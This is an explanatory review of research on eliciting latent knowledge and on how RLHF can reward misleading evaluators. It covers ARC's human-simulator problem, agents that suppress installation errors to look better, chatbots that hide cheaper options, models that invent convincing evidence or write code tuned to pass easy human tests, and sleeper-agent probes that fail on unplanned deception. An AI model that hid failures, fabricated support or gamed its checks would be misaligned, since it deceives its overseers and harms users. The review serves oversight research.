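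The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well on the new data as the direct translator, but it will still miss an attack that depends on physics no person understands, such as an unknown way to corrupt a computer's memory.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Even assuming the assistants are honest, Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. With limited resources, the predictor could contain knowledge that the assistants never manage to teach anyone.

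With better labels, the evaluator-predicting policy has to predict a better-informed evaluator, so it is wrong less often. This is an improvement, but it falls short of the guarantee ARC is looking for. Some approvals of bad outcomes would remain, involving facts that even the best-informed evaluator could not discover.

### Which policy is simpler to learn

If the labels can't separate two reporters, the result depends on which one is easier to learn. At first sight, that is the direct translator, which answers honestly. It only has to locate the facts people ask about within the predictor, whereas the human simulator needs a complete model of how people understand the world, including how they draw conclusions from a video. A penalty on complexity should therefore push training towards the translator.

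The translator's complexity depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents it as particles and someone asks how many people are in the room, the translator has to specify which arrangements of particles count as a person. That specification could be even longer if the predictor used a more basic description, such as physical fields. The human simulator's complexity depends on how people think, which doesn't change when the predictor grows. The translator could eventually become the more complex of the two, and the penalty on complexity would then favour the human simulator.

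Christiano and his co-authors give an example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. To report on an object, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The length of the rules people use to predict how objects move grows more slowly. For large enough objects, specifying a simulation of the people therefore takes less information than specifying the translator.

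In the counterexample, the human simulator gains its advantage because the predictor's concepts have moved further from human ones, so the system doesn't need to get better at modelling people. It could become more likely to tell people what they would believe anyway just by getting better at physics.

Penalising the reporter for the time it takes to answer seems more promising. The human simulator has to draw conclusions throughout its model of human beliefs to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this saving to matter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this reply as less convincing than those to other proposals, and leaves open whether a clever set of questions could make honesty the faster strategy.

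They do show that rewarding speed can favour prediction in some cases. For example, a thief might first tamper with the camera, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera shows a false picture, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. To find out whether it really is safe, the reporter would have to follow the thief's plan further. If training rewards quick answers, the reporter may learn to stop as soon as it knows what people will believe.

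### Penalising a model of the evaluator

Christiano's point about reuse suggests that developers could stop the reporter from using what the system already knows about people to predict its evaluator's answers. But a reporter trained on human answers can learn a model of human judgement from those answers, and Christiano and colleagues expect that building such a model could still be simpler than learning to translate. Kumar and Garrabrant propose keeping knowledge of people out of a system, which has the same problem wherever people supply the labels.

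In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the entries into families and gives a counterexample to each. One family would penalise a reporter for containing a model of people, wherever the model came from. In one version, developers train another AI to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activations. If that AI succeeds, the reporter probably contains a human simulator, and training penalises the reporter.

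The test has to distinguish predicting people's answers from answering correctly, because the two give the same result on easy questions. Developers could ask the second AI to predict what people say when they are unsure, or how unsure they say they are. A human simulator should contain information that helps with this and that a direct translator needs less.

ARC's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. It still gives the answers a person would give, but its internal workings are arranged so that another AI can't easily use them for anything else. Cryptographers study a strong form of such scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, but ARC notes that much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it received. Scrambling adds complexity, but if simulating a person is far simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator can still be simpler than the translator.

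The penalty falls only on human modelling that the second AI can detect, so it pushes training towards forms that are harder to detect. This concern does not depend on a network discovering advanced cryptography by accident. As with human auditors, the test would be a better check if developers kept it out of training, but they would then need another way to remove the human simulators it found.

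### Reasoning like a person without trying to please one

One reading of the human simulator is that it wants to look good. Another is that the reporter works out answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor. On this second reading, the reporter learned from questions that people can answer, so it reasons about as well as people do. When a question requires knowledge that people lack, the reporter gets it wrong because it cannot work out the right answer, even though the predictor contains it.

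A reporter trained on perfect labels can match them by reasoning as people do, without representing the person who wrote them, just as a pupil can learn arithmetic without imagining the teacher. A reporter might also use concepts quite unlike human ones and still fail on the same kind of question, because it ignores the information in the predictor. On this reading, giving the reporter an honest objective wouldn't solve the problem, and developers would need a reporter structured to draw its answers from the predictor.

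This fits the diamond example well, since Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside there, but it fits Christiano's instrumental policy less well, because that policy answers strategically when the labels contain mistakes. A reporter that only reasons like a careful person would score worse than that policy on those labels. Predictable label errors therefore favour a reporter that models its particular evaluator over one that only reasons like a careful person.

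If careful human reasoning can settle a question that the evaluator reliably gets wrong, a reporter that reasons for itself could answer it correctly, while one that predicts the evaluator would repeat her mistake. The difference matters less for the vault. If either kind of reporter says the diamond is safe whenever the video looks convincing, the AI's search will favour convincing videos.

### Why honesty might be the natural result

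Christiano wrote in 2021 that he had been discussing alignment with machine learning researchers for seven years. He had the impression that a large share of the optimists expected developers to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the training measure. He also found many alignment researchers very sceptical of this approach.

One straightforward argument for the optimists' view is that a model that predicts the world well already has to work out what is happening in it. Translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions, and the model would then not need a separate account of what people believe. The complexity counterexample depends on the model's concepts being very different from human ones. Language models learn from human writing, so they may use largely human concepts, which would make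 translation simple. Christiano and his co-authors allow for this possibility, but point out that researchers can recognise only some of what happens inside a large language model, and that more capable models could become harder to understand.

They describe a second kind of optimist, who expects honest reporting to become difficult only for systems far beyond human ability. In that case, developers could get help solving the problem from weaker systems whose work people can break into pieces and check. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

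A related hope is that honesty established early will last. Developers could train an honest reporter for a simple predictor, whose concepts are easy to translate, and then adapt the reporter step by step as the predictor improves. At each step, updating its translation should take less change than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor might develop a new way of predicting alongside the old one. The reporter would need a new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part alone could be easier. The reporter might then answer honestly about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and tell people what they would believe about the rest. Such a reporter would be especially hard to catch because it would answer many test questions honestly.

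### Testing for honesty on hard questions

Some experiments support the optimists' assumption that models have knowledge to report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that these estimates improve with scale. It also cites a study from the same year by Burns and colleagues, which found, without using true-or-false labels, patterns in models' internal activations that track whether a statement is true. But the diamond example already assumes that the model knows the truth, and the dispute is over whether training on people's answers leads the model to report it.

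This is hard to test because researchers need to know the right answers, and in the situation they care about, nobody does. One workaround is *sandwiching*, in which researchers train or supervise a model using people who know less than it does, or whom they have deliberately hampered. Experts who know more than the model then judge the result.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains a character called Alice and untruthfully when it contains one called Bob. The researchers also picked out the easiest and hardest quarters of the questions in each dataset. Researchers can therefore fit a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on easy questions with truthful answers, then check whether it still finds the truth when the questions are hard or the model is giving Bob's answers.

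The design tests whether someone can recover knowledge that a model isn't reporting. It can't show how often ordinary training produces a model that withholds knowledge, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to give false answers. The hard questions are also hard only relative to the rest of the dataset. The researchers had correct labels for them, so these questions are very different from tampering that no person could understand.

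To test Christiano's concern more directly, researchers could plant predictable mistakes in the labels of easy questions and train a model on them. They would then ask the model harder questions that the evaluator gets wrong, and count how often it repeats the evaluator's mistake. By varying the share of wrong labels and how predictable they are, they could find where training switches from favouring honest answers to favouring predictions of the evaluator. In the constructed example, the switch happens when the predictor starts to fit the labels better. In a real network it could happen earlier or later, depending on which policy is easier to learn.

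*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes using a language model's ability to predict evaluators. Developers would train the model on judgements of varying quality, each labelled with its quality. In deployment, they would ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. If the model learns how judgements change as oversight improves, it might extend that pattern beyond the evaluators in its training data. Predicting evaluators more accurately would then bring its answers closer to the truth.

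ARC had considered similar proposals among the prize entries and objected that the model might learn to predict an evaluator who is somewhat better than the best one in training but can still miss some kinds of tampering. Labelling each judgement with its quality makes it harder for the model to settle on one such evaluator. The model might instead learn what the actual labelling process produces at each level of quality, and behave badly when developers ask for a level that the process could never have produced. Developers could look for early signs of this by leaving their best evaluators' judgements out of training and checking whether the model can predict them. Success would show that the model can extrapolate to the best evaluators developers have, but they would have no judgements from an ideal evaluator to test it against.

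## The case that modelling people better narrows the gap

An evaluator who approves of a bad output has usually missed something. The vault's owner likes the video because she doesn't know about the screen in front of the camera, and she would change her mind if someone told her. Her informed approval, the judgement she would give if she knew everything relevant, depends only on what she wants, while her actual approval also depends on what she saw and believed.

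A crude model of the owner predicts that she likes videos with a diamond in them. A better one includes her reasons: she wants the diamond to stay in the vault, and she takes the video as evidence that it has. A system with the better model can predict that she will approve of the screen and that she would object if she knew about it. The optimistic argument starts from the point that correcting for someone's mistakes requires knowing where her approval departs from her wishes, just as manipulating her does.

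Better knowledge of people can also lower an AI's error rate, but the opposing argument is about what happens at a given level of accuracy. Optimists therefore also need to explain how knowledge of the evaluator could reduce the reward for wrong answers.

### Two uses for the same knowledge

A model of the evaluator can help a policy choose its outputs, or it can help developers interpret the feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate the second use with the simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball. If developers knew that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could attribute her approval to grasping instead of to what the hand actually did, and reward grasping in later training.

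A policy that knew the same fact could use it to skip the grasping. More accurate knowledge of the evaluator therefore widens the gap when the policy uses it to seek approval, but can narrow the gap when it is used to interpret her feedback.

Assistance games extend this use of feedback to all human behaviour. They are mathematical models in which a person and an AI cooperate on the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are. The AI treats her actions as evidence of her preferences, whether she is choosing a route or comparing two answers. RLHF is a special case in which her only actions are comparisons. The AI's success depends on her real preferences, so tricking her into approving gains it nothing and spoils its evidence. But to learn from her actions, the AI must assume something about how her preferences lead to them.

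### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when that assumption is wrong in one particular way. Their evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, of a longer history of events. She forms a belief about which history produced it and judges the observation by the average value of the histories she considers possible. If B(s|o) is the probability she gives to history *s* after observing *o*, and G(s) is the true value of that history to her, then

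apparent value of *o* = Σ B(s|o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all histories. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. It therefore learns the apparent values, and favours the policy that looks best to her.

Her *overestimation error* is the average amount by which a policy's histories look better than they are, counting only the histories that do look better. Her *underestimation error* is the corresponding average for histories that look worse than they are. If outputs are either right or wrong, and she either accepts or rejects them, the overestimation error equals the gap, which is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved.

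The paper defines two failures by comparison with the truly best policy, without requiring any intent from the AI. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it increases the overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation error but achieves less, because it sacrifices too much value to make its good performance visible. The researchers compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

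Their main result assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't one that RLHF favours, then RLHF's choice must show at least one of the two failures. This follows from a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy RLHF chooses has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best policy.

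In one example, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (software for running calculations on the card), or try to install CUDA with an extra command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log shows it with or without the extra command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

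Stopping is worth 1 point, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

| Agent's policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
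| Install CUDA, hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide installation errors because doing so looks best to the human evaluator, even though installing openly is best. This is deceptive inflation, with an overestimation error of 1.5 points.

The agent would install openly if the evaluator were more suspicious and put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But that suspicion causes trouble when the agent ought to stop. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, and she is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is still worth 1, but she now values it at −4.4. She correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification.

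If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, she would know how often a log that shows no error hides a failure, and her mistakes would cancel out on average. Real evaluators don't know exactly how the agent behaves, so Lang and colleagues asked what developers could do if they knew what the evaluator believed.

### Working back from beliefs to values

The paper's second example shows how developers could use the evaluator's beliefs. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the normal log reports only failures, so a log with no failures may mean that the agent installed NumPy or that it stopped before trying. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it. If she is 90% sure that a log with no failures means success,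 standard RLHF teaches the agent to stop, because stopping looks almost as good to her as succeeding and can't produce a visible failure.

To correct this, the procedure first calculates the value of stopping. If the rewards for different events add up, it can find the value of having Python by comparing two visible failures to install NumPy, one with Python installed and one without. It then finds that the silent log looks 4.5 points better than stopping really is. The evaluator was 90% sure of success, so success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping. An agent trained on these values therefore installs NumPy.

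Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the procedure knew exactly.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Corrected RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
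| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Install with normal log | Stop | Install with normal log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Install with normal log | Install with long log | Install with normal log |

Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of the cases, and the corrected version found it in three. The correction fails in the first case because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, her feedback fits a value of 11 for both as well as it fits 1 for success without suppression and 21 for success with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors. The same ambiguity exists in the 10% CUDA case, where the researchers attribute the correct result to luck.

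More feedback of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons determine the true values only up to a constant and a set of changes she would never notice. Each of these changes averages to zero under every belief she forms, and some assignment of rewards to events could produce it. In the NumPy example no such change exists, so the procedure recovers the values completely. In another case they construct, some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

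### Beliefs about features

People who judge a long task don't assign a probability to every way it could have gone. Lang and Forré assume instead that they think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security flaw. The evaluator attaches a reward to each feature and adds up the rewards of the features she perceives:

her rating = Σ perceived strength of feature × reward for feature

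true value = Σ actual strength of feature × reward for feature

The rewards are the same in both sums, so developers who know what she perceived can learn the rewards from her ratings and apply them to the facts. In one example, a child rates four stories, and the four resulting equations are enough to show that she likes scary stories and stories told out of order, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons.

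In another example, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in one piece of code and sees none in the others. Her ratings don't show how much she minds flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws fits her ratings as well as one that penalises them. The ambiguity disappears if she also rates one piece of code in which she notices a flaw.

Suppose, for example, that she gives 2 points to valid code that looks safe and −3 to similar code with a flaw that she spots. A flaw must then be worth −5 to her. The procedure can return to flawed code that she rated at 2 because she missed the flaw, and correct its value to −3 so that training discourages it. This works even if she misses some flaws, as long as she notices every kind of flaw at least some of the time.

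The procedure also requires knowing that the flaw was there. In the vault, thefts the owner can see are enough to show that she dislikes losing the diamond. Finding out when the diamond has gone is harder, and a human simulator would give the procedure the wrong facts because it reports what she would believe. Correcting the evaluator's feedback can therefore separate what she wants from what she believes, but developers still need a source of information more reliable than she is.

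Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply both the facts and the evaluator's view of them. One version of the model would read everything that happened, and its internal activations would stand in for the actual features. Another version would represent what the evaluator perceived. Developers would train a linear function to predict her ratings from the second version's activations, then apply it to the first version's activations.

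If the evaluator lacks only information, developers could show the second version just what she saw. If she also lacks skill, they could prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable stage of its training. The authors call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they haven't tested it. However, a model's activations sometimes reveal that a statement is false even when its output treats the statement as true, so a model told to think like a careless reviewer might still represent the flaw that the reviewer would miss.

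If the method worked, progress in AI would help it. A more capable model could detect faults that people miss, and one that modelled people better could more accurately represent what they had noticed. The same abilities make an approval-seeking policy more dangerous, but here they would improve the reward.

### Feedback after the outcome

Developers can also correct an evaluator's beliefs before she gives feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), where the evaluator learns the likely consequences of following the AI's advice before judging it.

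Their main experiment used chatbots in an online shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about the features. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and some also wanted the cheapest product that met it. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

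A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose between two chatbots at a time. It judged some pairs straight after the conversation. In the hindsight condition, it judged after the simulated outcome showed whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train smaller models as chatbots.

With immediate feedback, the chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true score was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Feedback given after the outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. Both chatbots started from the same model, so the difference came from what the evaluator knew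 when giving feedback.

Two hundred people then shopped with chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8B. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
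|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, although one served its customers far worse. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

These people tested finished chatbots, but all the training feedback came from the simulated customer. The researchers checked the simulated customer on ten shopping scenarios, and each time it preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and it is much easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a policy recommendation was sound.

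Hindsight also helps only with the facts it reveals. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 one as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. A customer who later learns only that the dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to complain, so the feedback rewards the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper model. The study also tested a form of hindsight that reveals all the outcome information, but developers rarely have that outside a simulation.

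The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. They depend on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it, so the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating. When the researchers had the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulate the outcomes, the true score was still positive, at 0.12. Liang and colleagues expect better simulators to provide better feedback as AI advances. The difference between 0.12 and 0.18 is consistent with this, but it is not much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures.

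### Separating preferences from mistakes

Correcting for an evaluator's mistakes requires knowing which of her judgements are mistakes. Suppose she regularly prefers confident answers. She may like confidence for its own sake, or she may wrongly take it as a sign of accuracy. Both explanations predict the same choices. Her choices can even fit the absurd explanation that she always mistakenly chooses the opposite of what she wants.

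Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that developers can't learn both a person's values and her way of making choices from her behaviour without making further assumptions. This counts against the simplest version of the optimistic case, because a system could predict every choice she makes and still fail to identify which ones she would regret.

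Optimists can reply that developers have other evidence. Developers often know what an evaluator could see, and they can reasonably assume that when she approves a video, she isn't endorsing a theft it didn't show. They can also give her the missing information and ask again. Once the shoppers learned what they had bought, their average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, which suggests that their first ratings were mistaken by their own standards.

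This reply also assumes that people's later judgement is closer to what they really want. That seems safe when a television turns out to lack a required feature. It is less safe when good advice turns out badly by chance, because people may blame the adviser for bad luck. And if someone changes her mind after a long conversation with a persuasive AI, developers can't easily tell whether the AI informed or manipulated her.

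### When developers misjudge the evaluator

Even if developers know what kind of mistake an evaluator makes, they can get its size wrong. Suppose the evaluator in the NumPy example is only 10% sure that silence means success, but developers assume 20%. The evaluator rates the silent log half a point above stopping, so developers conclude that success is worth 2.5 points more than stopping, when the true figure is 5. A success with the long log is worth 4 points more than stopping, so the corrected procedure teaches the agent to produce the long log, just as standard RLHF does.

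An error of the same size can also be harmless. If she is 90% sure and developers assume 80%, they put the value of success at about 5.6 points, and the agent still does the right thing. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity remains, small enough errors about beliefs produce correspondingly small errors in the inferred values, though how small they have to be depends on the case.

Standard RLHF also makes an assumption about the evaluator, which is that she saw everything. When developers know this is false, an approximate correction may well be better than none, but the constructed case in which a correction did worse than standard RLHF shows that this isn't guaranteed.

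Developers who are unsure what the evaluator believes can also use a broader model of her beliefs. Lang and Forré show that this model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact one allows. It then gives the right values as long as no ambiguity remains. But broadening the model never reduces the ambiguity and may add to it, so developers who are less sure about the evaluator may need more varied feedback from her.

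A policy can still over-optimise the corrected values by producing more of the mistakes the correction misses, so developers would need to keep checking the correction against fully informed judgements as the policy changes.

### Understanding people and helping them

Predicting what better-informed people would approve of doesn't narrow the gap by itself. A system may predict that people would object to its output if they knew more and produce it anyway because it earns approval, just as a fraudster may understand his victims' wishes very well and still cheat them.

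The proposals for correcting feedback change what the policy is rewarded for, so they don't rely on it to use its knowledge of the evaluator kindly. If a hidden failure lowers the reward even when the evaluator overlooks it, the policy gains nothing by hiding it, however well it understands her. Cotra's argument that misleading people can earn more reward than honesty then no longer applies where the correction is accurate, though it still applies where the correction misses a mistake. Even an accurate reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will behave well in situations unlike those in training. Developers might catch some of the remaining cases by looking inside the network for signs of deception, as Shah suggested.

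Training on approval improves the policy's model of its evaluator even if nobody plans it. The corrections, however, improve only if developers build them, find out what evaluators saw and believed, and obtain some better-informed judgements. If developers make a model more capable and keep training it on immediate approval, it may understand people's wishes better, but its reward will still depend on what evaluators notice.

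## The main RLHF experiment on misleading human evaluators and the dispute over it

In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how far standard RLHF teaches a model to pass off wrong answers as correct. They trained models on approval, using tasks with known answers, and had people judge the outputs before and after training, which took about 150 hours of human evaluation. They found that RLHF made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate, and presented the results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. Three other researchers later examined the code and argued that faults in the training setup could explain much of the effect.

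### Misleading answers that nobody asked for

In most earlier experiments on misleading AI, researchers produced the behaviour on purpose. In one, they told a model in its prompt to deceive people. In another, they trained "sleeper agents", models that write vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. In a third, they used rewards designed to encourage flattery and more serious misbehaviour. These experiments showed that models can learn to mislead, but they did not show whether ordinary training would teach them to.

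Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour "I-Sophistry" when researchers induce it on purpose and "U-Sophistry" when developers never intended it. The behaviour counts as unintended only if nobody designed the reward, training examples or prompts to encourage it.

Researchers already knew that ordinary rewards could lead to unintended reward hacking, but people usually noticed it. For example, an AI trained to play a boat game went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summariser trained on an automatic score wrote barely readable summaries. A policy can fool a reward model more easily than it can fool people, because it is trained on the reward model's scores, not on the verdicts of the people who will judge it later. To fool those people, it has to exploit weaknesses they share with the reward model.

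### Two tasks and three rewards

One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each question, three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. Wen and colleagues kept this answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues first trained the model, Llama-2-7B (about seven billion parameters), to imitate existing answers and arguments.

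The other task came from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. The problems have an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. For this task the researchers used Deepseek-Coder-7B, a model of similar size built for programming.

The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

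For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. It predicted approval better than true correctness, which had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

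The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. These evaluators had the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

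### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Approval rose in all three cases. With the general reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points, and in the other two it barely changed.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
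| APPS, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators' error rate is the share of all their verdicts that were wrong, whether they accepted a wrong output or rejected a correct one. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, it reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Each comparison of false positive rates uses about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

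These figures also show how the gap (outputs that were wrong yet approved) changed. Approval includes the wrong outputs that evaluators accept and the correct ones that they accept. Their error rate includes the wrong outputs that they accept and the correct ones that they reject. Adding the two counts the gap twice and each correct output once:

approval + evaluators' error rate = 2 × gap + accuracy

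With the general reward, the gap therefore widened by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If accuracy did not change in the other two cases, the gap widened by about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 14 points in programming. Each point of improvement in accuracy would lower these two figures by half a point.

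Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging outputs produced after RLHF as those produced before it. Those judging reading answers used the full three minutes in both cases. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in mistakes was also widespread. Among those judging reading answers, 71% made more mistakes after RLHF with the task-specific reward and 76% did with the general reward. Nine of the ten programming evaluators also made more mistakes, but with so few people, the programming result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

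Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were completely certain of a wrong answer. On the programming task, the increase was mostly in errors made with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because people who know a problem is hard are reluctant to call any solution free of bugs.

### How the errors became harder to catch

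Before RLHF, the reading model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsense or unrelated to its answer. Its arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After RLHF, its invented evidence fitted its answer better, its arguments were more consistent, and its fallacies were less obvious. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so finding a quotation in the passage didn't show that the answer was right.

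In the programming task, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five, even when they passed fewer of the APPS benchmark's own tests than the initial model's programs did. For one problem, the share of APPS tests passed fell from 58.3% before RLHF to 26.8% after, but the later program passed every test its evaluator wrote.

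The later programs were also harder to read. The incorrect ones had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of following the code's logic. They also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators checked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The policy wasn't trained on these evaluators' tests. It had learned to pass easy tests, and people under time pressure predictably wrote easy tests too. Wen and colleagues raise the possibility that RLHF taught the policy to predict human tests, but they didn't look for such predictions inside it.

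### Training on the truth

To check whether the flawed rewards caused the effect, the researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward. A reading answer earned reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed all its tests. Evaluators then judged outputs on 160 of the original questions.

Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward gave the model no incentive to improve its arguments, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. This is strong evidence that what the reward measures matters, since reinforcement learning alone didn't make wrong answers much more convincing. But it can't show whether the flaws in the original rewards were typical of ordinary RLHF.

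### A detector that stopped working

Wen and colleagues also tested a method for catching misleading outputs by examining a model's internal activations. Other researchers had used it on a sleeper agent, recording its activations for two short exchanges, one in which it confirmed that it was a helpful AI and one in which it denied this. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction inside the network, and they could check how far the activations for any new output pointed that way. This simple probe separated the sleeper agent's deliberately flawed programs from its sound ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

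Wen and colleagues strengthened the probe with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing on the programs from their own RLHF model. They concluded that developers shouldn't assume a detector that catches planted deception will also catch unplanned deception.

A probe may have less to detect in the RLHF-trained model than in a sleeper agent. A sleeper agent switches between two kinds of behaviour when it encounters its trigger, and the switch probably leaves a clear trace. A small model that writes a faulty program may have no internal representation of the fault for a probe to find, even though the program would still mislead people. The experiment didn't test whether the model could identify its own errors.

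### What the policy and the reward model couldn't read

The main challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who began their work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. They originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They posted their findings in December 2025 as *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* and presented them at ICLR 2026.

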